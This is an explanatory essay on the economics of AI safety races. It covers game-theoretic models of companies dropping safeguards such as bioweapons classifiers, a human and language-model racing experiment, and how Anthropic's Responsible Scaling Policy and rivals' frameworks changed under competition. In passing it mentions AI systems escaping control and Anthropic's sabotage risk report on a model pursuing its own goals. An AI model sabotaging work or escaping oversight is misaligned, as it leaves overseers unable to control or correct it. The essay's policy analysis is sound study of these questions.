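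In terms of the original quantities, the threshold is (c + s − h)/(s + e). Higher liability lowers the threshold, while a larger gain in customers raises it. If s is 10 instead of 2, the threshold becomes 10/11, or about 0.91, and a company with a δ of 0.9 will drop its safeguard even if its rival notices within one quarter.

Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If two companies each expect the other to drop the safeguard, both can keep dropping it indefinitely, since neither gains by being the only one to keep it. Game theorists have shown that if the companies are patient enough, almost any level of cooperation between none and full can also be stable.

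Permanent punishment is also risky when evidence is poor, because one false rumour about a rival's classifier would end cooperation for good. Milder strategies avoid this. The best known, tit for tat, begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. It won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, but came fourteenth of fifty in a close replication about 25 years later.

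When an AI company punishes a rival by dropping its own safeguard, it exposes the public to more of the harm that the safeguard was meant to prevent. A company that cares about that harm may be unwilling to retaliate, and a rival that knows this has less to fear from dropping a safeguard first.

### Secrecy, numbers and a finish line

When safeguards are hidden, n, the number of periods before anyone notices that one has been dropped, is larger. A company that is losing customers may not know whether its rival has a laxer classifier or a better model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) similarly find that mutual restraint on the pace of development is harder to sustain the longer companies can hide their progress.

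It is even harder to detect when a company weakens a safeguard without dropping it entirely. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can invest more or less in safety and may disagree about what they promised, so there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it. A company can also fall short unintentionally because it did not foresee the effects of a small cut.

The number of companies matters too. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the factors relevant to collusion. In this model, its effect depends on whether the damage grows with the number of companies that drop their safeguards. With five companies, one that drops its safeguard alone takes 2 from each of its four rivals and earns 107. If each dropped safeguard costs every other company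 1, each company earns 95 when everyone drops, and the threshold stays at 2/3. But if the damage to each company totals 1 however many others drop their safeguards, perhaps because a single scandal is enough to bring in strict regulation, each earns 98 when everyone drops, and the threshold rises to 8/9.

Adding companies also raises the chance that at least one is impatient or reckless. If each has an independent 90% chance of being patient enough to cooperate, the chance that they all are is 81% with two companies and 59% with five. In an assurance game, one company that is certain to drop its safeguard can be enough to make the others drop theirs.

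Repeated cooperation depends on the threat of later punishment, which disappears in the last round. If both companies know which round is last, both will drop the safeguard then. Since both know this, they have nothing to lose by dropping it in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In experiments, however, people rarely behave this way and often cooperate until shortly before the end. Even a small doubt that the other player reasons this strictly can make early cooperation worthwhile.

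Even a chance that the race will end soon can lead a company to drop a safeguard. Suppose a company would normally value next year's profit at 95% of this year's, but sees a 30% chance that one developer will win the race for good within the year. Its discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, just below the two-thirds needed to make keeping the safeguard worthwhile. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that one or two more years of progress at the current rate would probably produce what he calls powerful AI. A company that agrees, and expects the first developer to build it to stay ahead, has much less reason to protect a long-term understanding with its rivals.

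Those are two separate beliefs, and the second is open to doubt. Askell and colleagues warn that AI could progress so fast that the competition resembles a single round, but they call the case for a definite end point speculative. Development may instead be an endless race to stay ahead. They also cite research suggesting that late entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and face less uncertainty about the market and its rules. If being first brings little advantage, companies gain less by cutting safety work to save time.

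### The argument that safety pays

Many economists would question the premise that dropping a safeguard is profitable. Companies in other industries have commercial reasons to spend heavily on safety, and they do so without constant danger of a race to the bottom. If these reasons are strong enough for AI developers, h is large, s is small or negative, and both companies keep their safeguards without any agreement.

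Customers affect s. A bank that offers the public a chatbot has good reason to prefer a model that is hard to misuse, and it may pay more for one. If enough buyers share this preference, a company that drops its safeguard loses business, so s becomes negative. In the dilemma above, where c and h are both 1, any negative value of s makes keeping the safeguard the better choice.

Liability raises h, which is an expected cost. If dropping a safeguard adds a 1% chance per year of a lawsuit costing 400, then h is at least 4, and both companies keep the safeguard. Insurers can strengthen this effect by charging more to a company without the safeguard, which turns a remote risk into a yearly bill that managers will notice. They can also require an inspection before offering cover, which makes it harder to drop the safeguard secretly.

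Staff affect both h and the time it takes rivals to notice. Some skilled researchers will leave a company they consider careless. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Departures like his deprive a company of expertise and alert outsiders to problems they could not have seen themselves.

Technical progress lowers c. Amodei suggests that companies might share advances that make classifiers more efficient, which would reduce the saving from dropping one. If c were close to zero and few legitimate customers were refused, even a small risk to a company's reputation would outweigh the gain from dropping the classifier.

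Some companies will also pay for safety because their leaders think it is right. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case and consider it an implausible description of real companies. They warn that treating companies as purely profit-seeking can be self-fulfilling, presumably because a company that expects only selfishness from its rivals has less reason to restrain itself.

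These forces work best when a failure hurts the buyer or the developer, as when a model leaks a customer's data. But customers have little reason to pay for a bioweapons classifier and cannot easily judge how well it works, so their choices do little to reduce s.

Liability is weaker here too. Victims would have to trace an attack to a particular model, and no company can pay out more than it owns. Suppose dropping a classifier adds a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing 100,000, and the company is worth 2,000. The expected harm to society is 100, but the company's expected loss is at most 2. If c + s is 3, the company still gains by dropping the classifier. An insurer might not be able to cover such a loss either. A start-up with few assets and no reputation to protect would have an even lower h than an established developer.

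A company's decision also depends on its managers' estimate of h, which may be too low. Askell and colleagues note that companies can be overconfident about systems whose failures are hard to predict. They would then invest too little in safety, even if the true cost of failure were high enough to deter them from doing so.

The comparison with other industries also supports self-regulation less than it first seems to. Askell and colleagues ask why pharmaceutical companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that established industries bear more of the cost of their failures, through regulation and liability as well as market pressure and self-regulation. If so, safety is profitable for a drug company partly because the law makes its failures more expensive.

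## What models and experiments on AI races find

In the two-company game of the last section, a company that drops a safeguard saves money and wins customers. Most published models of AI races add time, so a company that skips safety work also finishes sooner. Their results differ on whether competition makes companies release AI systems too early or too late, and on whether a race becomes safer when rivals know more about each other. These differences come mostly from assumptions about who suffers in a disaster and whether companies can react to one another.

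### A race that happens once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. It assumes that this AI would be powerful enough to transform the world, which gives every team a reason to finish first, if necessary by skimping on precautions. The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In this model, more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the chance of disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other.

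An example with invented numbers shows how these effects can arise. Two teams each have a skill score, drawn at random between 0 and 10, and the higher score wins. A team can add one point by skipping some safety work, but if it wins after doing so, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and losing is worth 0.

- **Information.** If neither team knows any scores, skipping the work raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 59.5%. A fifth of those wins end in disaster, so its chance of a safe win falls to 47.6%, and it does the work. But a team that knows it is half a point behind will certainly lose if it does the work, and has an 80% chance of a safe win if it alone skips it. The leader can foresee this and may skip the work too.
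- **Number of teams.** With five teams and no information, skipping the work raises a team's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, and its chance of a safe win to 24%. Now every team skips it.
- **Enmity.** Suppose that a team values a rival's safe win at 0.9. The team that is half a point behind now prefers to lose, since 0.9 is more than the 0.8 it could expect from skipping the work.

These results all assume a single race with one winner and one choice, and Askell and colleagues doubted that AI development has an endpoint at which one company wins. They also expected the prospect of a large shared loss to encourage cooperation, but in later models that effect depends on whether a company can reduce the danger by holding back.

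### When a disaster hits everyone

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes a 2025 model by Tan in which two companies wait for the right moment to release a powerful AI. The first to release pays an entry cost and gets most of the market, and the second gets the rest. If the AI turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same loss. In the model, this shared loss does nothing to slow the race.

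Suppose the entry cost is 1, the leader gets 80% of a market worth 3, the AI is safe with a probability of 90%, and a disaster costs each company 20. Their expected payoffs are:

leader: 0.8 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 − 1 = −0.84

follower: 0.2 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.46

Both companies lose money, and both would be better off if neither released anything. But a company that expects its rival to release would rather lead than follow, so they race. The cost of the disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a company compares them, as the damage e did in the last section.

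With these numbers, the companies race at an expected loss whenever the market is worth between about 1.9 and 4.2, a range Kapelko calls the "Suicide Region". If a disaster cost each company 200 instead of 20, the lower limit would stay the same and the upper limit would rise to about 29, so a worse disaster widens the range in which companies race at an expected loss. Sharing the market more equally helps because it reduces the advantage of being first.

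Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result because the companies in their model can reduce the danger by slowing down. At every moment, each of two companies chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed rate below full speed, which steadily raises a safety threshold. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

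In the cooperative outcome, called pacing, a company that is behind develops at full speed. The leader races to the threshold or a chosen distance above it, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once both companies are level with the threshold, they advance only as fast as safety does.

Whether pacing can last depends on four numbers. A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Safety improves at a speed g, where full speed is 1. The last number, λ, summarises the risk of disaster from racing as a constant rate. There are three cases:

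| Risk of disaster | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

A company at full speed gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that keeps pace with safety. If both race, each company's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both kept pace with safety, because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. Once the risk exceeds that amount, both would prefer that neither race. But a company that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these two amounts are 0.5 and 1. When the risk is between them, the companies are in something like the assurance game of the last section, where each will hold back if it expects the other to.

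Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster or companies are more patient. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

The result depends on the assumption that a disaster ruins the companies themselves. That is plausible if an AI system escapes everyone's control, but less so for an attack with a biological weapon, which the model's developer might well survive. Because λ counts only the companies' own losses, it could be small in that case even if the danger to the public were great, and the companies would race.

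Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy, mentioned in the last section, matters mainly when the risk is intermediate. A company that speeds up in secret for a time L builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. The companies won't pace at low risk even with full openness, and at high enough risk they can pace however long L is.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use what they learn only to decide how much safety to give up. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response discourages companies from speeding up in the first place. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help if companies have time to respond to what they see.

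### Releasing too early or too late

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies that each have a finished AI model and do not know whether it is safe. Each company can release its model immediately, or test it privately for one period and then decide whether to release it. The tests never flag a safe model as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one. Release reveals whether the model is safe. If it is unsafe, it does harm, and the company pays its share of the damage and withdraws it. A company that releases a safe model before its rival keeps more than half of the market after the rival enters.

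Suppose first that the tests are perfect, so companies learn nothing extra by releasing early. A safe model earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs 1 in liability, and each model has a 55% chance of being unsafe. An early release loses 0.10 on average in the first period (0.45 − 0.55). If the two companies cared only about their combined profit, both would wait.

Competition can lead companies to release early. If the first company to release keeps 80% of the market instead of 50%, it gains 0.30 in the second period, provided both models are safe. If the safety of each model is independent of the other's, both are safe about 20% of the time, and the expected gain is 0.06. If the models are so alike that they are always safe or unsafe together, both are safe 45% of the time, and the expected gain is 0.135. That exceeds the 0.10 loss from releasing early, so each company releases early whatever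 the other does.

With the smaller gain of 0.06, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A company that releases alone bears the whole loss of 0.10 and would have done better to wait. If both release, they share the market and each bears a loss of only 0.05, so a company that expects the other to release prefers to release too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both companies would earn more if both waited.

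The opposite problem arises when tests are poor and the models are alike, because each company can learn whether its own model is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Suppose that the two models are always safe or unsafe together, that they are unsafe with a probability of 60%, that tests catch 75% of unsafe models and that the first company keeps 60% of the market. The formulas of Choi and colleagues then give these profits for the company named on the left:

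| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Company releases now** | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **Company waits** | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Each company gets a higher payoff by waiting, whatever its rival does. Both therefore wait and get 0.07 each, though they would get 0.10 each if both released. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means being cautious and letting the rival test the technology by releasing it.

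"Too late" here means too late for the companies' profits. Choi and colleagues show that if a disaster would do enough damage to society, and the two periods matter about equally, the public is best off when neither company releases early. In that case, companies that wait in the hope of learning from each other benefit the public.

Choi and colleagues also calculate how much of the harm a company should pay for. If consumers gain C for every unit of profit from a safe model, the right liability is the total harm divided by 1 + C. When consumers gain three times as much as the company, it should bear a quarter of the harm. A company that had to pay for all the harm would hold back some releases that are worth the risk to society, because it collects only a quarter of the benefit. Setting liability correctly does not stop a race, since each company can still gain by being first. To address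 the race, they suggest reducing the advantage of moving first and encouraging more varied technology. Where the fear of missing out drives the race, they think direct regulation based on risk may be warranted.

The model assumes that a company can end the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. This assumption fits poorly with one of the paper's own proposals, public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such support may well weaken the advantage of moving first, but a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

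### When a rule goes too far

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and various co-authors use evolutionary game theory to study which strategies become common in AI races. Their models start with a population of developers who follow different simple strategies. Developers tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally one tries another strategy at random.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment based on one version of the race. In each round, two players each choose between Safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves them forward 1.5. Each earns 1 point in a round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and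 then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each.

At the end of the race, the winner, or each player in a tie, may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk, which the experimenters set, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

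If both players always choose Safe, each can expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 points, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. With a maximum risk of p, mutual safety is better when

59 > 68(1 − p)

which means that p must be greater than 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. Below that level, the players themselves do better if both are unsafe. The next table gives the expected points at the three risk levels in the experiment, for players who never change their choice.

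| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, a rule that forced both players to be safe would lower each player's result by 2.2 points, and since nobody outside the race is in danger, no one would gain. At 60%, the same rule would raise each player's result from 27.2 to 59 if both would otherwise have been unsafe. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the earlier evolutionary work as finding that regulation can encourage people to develop and adopt safe AI, but that over-regulation can keep valuable technology out of use.

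In 2022 Han and three co-authors proposed voluntary commitments to get around this problem. Developers can choose whether to pledge to act safely, and only those who break a pledge face a sanction. The idea is appealing in the game above because players would lose nothing by declining to pledge when the maximum risk is 10%, and would have good reason to pledge when it is 60%. At 60%, however, the pledge would need to be backed by a penalty. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who is unsafe in one round out of nine wins the whole prize, with only about a 7% chance of a setback. That is worth about 103 points, compared with 59 for staying safe in every round, so the expected penalty would have to exceed 44 points.

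This scheme would appeal to a regulator who cannot tell whether the risk is 10% or 60%, because developers decide for themselves whether to pledge. But they decide based on the risk to their own profits. If the danger fell on the public instead, they would decline to pledge for the same reason they do at 10%, and a compulsory rule might then be worth having.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues modeled AI development with journalists in place of a regulator. Developers choose whether to make a safe product, and users choose whether to adopt it. Users can pay for reporting that correctly identifies a developer as safe or unsafe with probability q, or follow free reporting that is no better than a coin toss. If everyone follows the paid reporting, a safe developer wins a share q of users and an unsafe one wins 1 − q. The safe product is then more profitable if safety costs less than 2q − 1 times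 what a developer earns from full adoption. A developer would therefore spend up to 80% of those earnings on safety if the reporting is right 90% of the time, but only up to 20% if it is right 60% of the time.

In the simulations, safe development collapsed when reporting was too inaccurate, or when good reporting or safety cost too much. The model assumes that an unsafe product harms its user, so it does not cover safeguards that mostly protect other people, such as a bioweapons classifier.

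### How people played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Each pair faced a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The prize was 100 points, worth £2.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the evolutionary model of this race, so its predictions can stand next to what people did:

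| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

Before collecting data, the researchers registered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations, far too small to distinguish from chance. People at 10% chose Unsafe more often than those in the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people had behaved in the first two, and because 69% of its members were from South Africa, against 23% in the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

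The evolutionary model predicts a collapse in unsafe play between 60% and 90%, but this did not happen. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the data more closely by assuming that players copy success only weakly and often act at random. That may fairly describe people in a 20-minute online game, but it also means that the payoffs, which are supposed to drive the model, explain little of what people did.

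A player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, also did not predict unsafe play. The opponent's previous move was a much better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe, and with the race at its average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.3 times as high for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in two other versions of the analysis. It also disappeared after a player's own unsafe move, when being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn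 against reading either as cause and effect. The experiment reasonably supports the idea that people respond to unsafe play with unsafe play, but it gives only weak evidence that falling behind makes them play unsafely.

Pham and colleagues then had seven language models play the same race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the models that chose Unsafe least often were GPT-5-nano (17% of the time), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%), while three Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time. People chose it 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came close, at 54%, but its pattern of moves differed from theirs. Each model tended to play in a narrow style, while people varied widely.

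It is unclear how well the language models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test only to another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing the code letters for the two options also changed how it played. Language models cannot yet replace human participants in studies of how people would behave in a race.

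### From the models to real companies

These models provide counterexamples to two common claims. Companies in the model by Choi and colleagues sometimes wait for each other, so competition does not always make companies release too early. In Tan's model, companies race towards a shared catastrophe at an expected loss, so the threat of one does not always make companies careful.

Determining which model describes the AI industry is much harder. None of these papers estimates the key quantities from companies' records, and small changes in those quantities can reverse a result. In the first example from Choi and colleagues, where the two companies' AI systems are either both safe or both unsafe, both companies release early if the first to release keeps 80% of the market. If it keeps 60%, the expected gain from releasing early falls from 0.135 to 0.045, and both companies wait. Economists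 disagree about how large the advantage of releasing first is in AI. Choi and colleagues argue that early companies benefit from users' data and from customers' reluctance to switch, but they also cite work suggesting that the benefit from data may be weaker in some markets.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a company would put outsiders at risk to get ahead. Its players were anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect and no law to obey, and their unsafe choices endangered only their own winnings.

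The race models also treat safety mainly as a loss of time or of position in the race. That suits testing before release and pauses in training, where delay is a large part of what the company gives up, but it suits a bioweapons classifier badly, because the classifier runs after the company has finished the model. A company that thought it was falling behind would gain more time by shortening its tests than by switching off its classifier.

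## What single companies have promised and whether they kept to it

Some AI companies have written competitor clauses, which make a safeguard depend on what other developers do. A clause can allow a company to lower its precautions when a rival has none, or require it to raise them when rivals do better. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has contained both kinds at different times. The company has published every version since 2023, so anyone can see how its promises changed as competition grew.

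### From a rogue state to any rival

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, which are sets of precautions that become stricter as models become more dangerous. The company promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not yet take the precautions its next model required. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

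Under this version, Anthropic measured the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems. It explained in a footnote that it did this to avoid a "race to the bottom". If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it "acceptable for ours to".

The main text allowed one exception, for a "situation of extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. The company could then envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", but only after consulting governments and, as far as possible, making its case in public. A competitor switching off a classifier would have fallen far short of such an emergency.

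The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, had a much broader exception in its eighteenth footnote. It applied if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

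Any careless developer could now trigger the exception, and Anthropic no longer had to consult governments first. It did promise to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. In 2024, unlike in 2023, a rival's dangerous model could be a reason to accept danger from Anthropic's own.

Arguing from small increments of risk is a problem because every company can do it. Suppose five companies sell models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and an attacker needs only one of them. Once one company drops its classifier, each of the other four can truthfully say that dropping its own would add little risk. If all four do so, no company has a strong reason to restore its classifier first, because the other unguarded models would still be available.

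### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. In the policy's introduction (2026), the company attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

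Anthropic gave up the promise before any rival had done what the company feared. The 2024 exception had applied only if a competitor was at or near a danger threshold without proper safeguards.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it gave competition as only part of the explanation. The company had found that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation.

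The last reason was that a single company might be unable to reach the strictest levels. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights, aimed at stopping the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic would have had to revise a promise to meet that standard even if it had no competitors.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who put more weight on rivals, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The rewrite is therefore evidence that competition weakens voluntary commitments, but it does not show that competition alone would have been enough to cause it.

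The old policy also created what Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe as a perverse incentive. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had reached it, the company would have had to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 then removed this threshold and kept only a higher one.

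### Three scenarios and a missing one

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July. Its Appendix A replaces the old exception with three commitments. The table is based on this version.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| "Anthropic in the lead" | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to develop one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
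| "Competitors have strong safety measures" | Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| "General upleveling" | Anthropic has "strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

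A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

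None of the three scenarios covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In such a race, Anthropic has no significant lead and not every competitor has strong safety measures, so Anthropic does not promise to delay. Yet the usual argument for legislation is about this situation.

The second commitment no longer applies if even one developer is careless. If Anthropic had four competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of having strong safety measures, there would be only a 66% chance that all four had them, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a critical newsletter, describes an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

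The new clauses also leave Anthropic free to go ahead when it knows little about its rivals, whereas the 2024 policy would have kept its safeguards in place. Under that policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and needed a reason to go lower. Now, as Williams and Freund point out, it starts from a lower level and goes higher only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

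In a close race with a careless rival, Anthropic's remaining obligations are mostly to explain its decisions. It must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it considers industry-wide risk high and partly justifies going ahead by citing what rivals are doing, the report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If that justification is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider pausing" even where no scenario applies.

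The third commitment could improve safeguards like classifiers. Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's published design if it is more accurate and costs no more to run. But the cost condition excludes safeguards that would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, which are the ones competition threatens most.

### Clauses at other companies

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

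That last condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, but it requires little if the other developer is very careless. On a scale of protection from 0 to 10, if OpenAI is at 8 and a rival releases a dangerous model at 1, OpenAI could drop to 2 and still be more protective than the rival. The requirement not to add meaningfully to overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it, and any further increase would look small next to the risk from the rival's unguarded model.

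In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify what a rival would have to do, or how far Google DeepMind could go in response.

Meta's framework from the same month had a similar effect because of how it defined risk. A threat counted towards the risk thresholds only if Meta's model would "uniquely enable" it. If a rival's model already offered the same dangerous help, Meta's model might no longer meet that test, and the company could then require fewer safeguards without invoking an exception.

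### Whether a weaker promise can be better

Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but give their own views, disliked version 3.0 when they first read it. They thought that, with the promise to pause in place, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation more. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, while a risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged high risk but defended a release would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken theirs without adding the new reports.

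They also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation than it had by then. It could also have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is required only under narrow conditions.

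Williams and Freund nevertheless came to a more favourable view after comparing the company's options. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, but it believed this would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the 2024 exception, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They prefer the last option because they think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a commitment it won't follow.

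Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defends the change on similar grounds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones, but he grants that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise. An earlier review comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* called the company's presentation misleading in practice, since the policy did not strictly require a pause and the commenter did not expect one.

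The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them. Breaking them makes it harder for governments and other companies to trust the next commitment. In an assurance game, that loss of trust could be enough to make companies drop their safeguards.

The argument that withdrawing the promise was honest is strongest if Anthropic would never have paused under the old policy. In that case, the public lost little except a false sense of security, and Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. But even a promise that a company might break can have an effect, because breaking it is embarrassing. By withdrawing the promise in advance, Anthropic made it less embarrassing to go ahead later with a model whose risks it considers too high.

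### The record on earlier promises

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, the company found four lapses:

- It completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced placeholder tests of a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities.
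- Tests in one field were not designed to establish the promised safety margin.

These failings were small, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk. Its response was more revealing than the failings, because it relaxed both of the requirements it had not met. It extended the deadline from three months to six and replaced the fixed safety margin with informal forecasts. Both changes had respectable reasons, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could measure the margin reliably.

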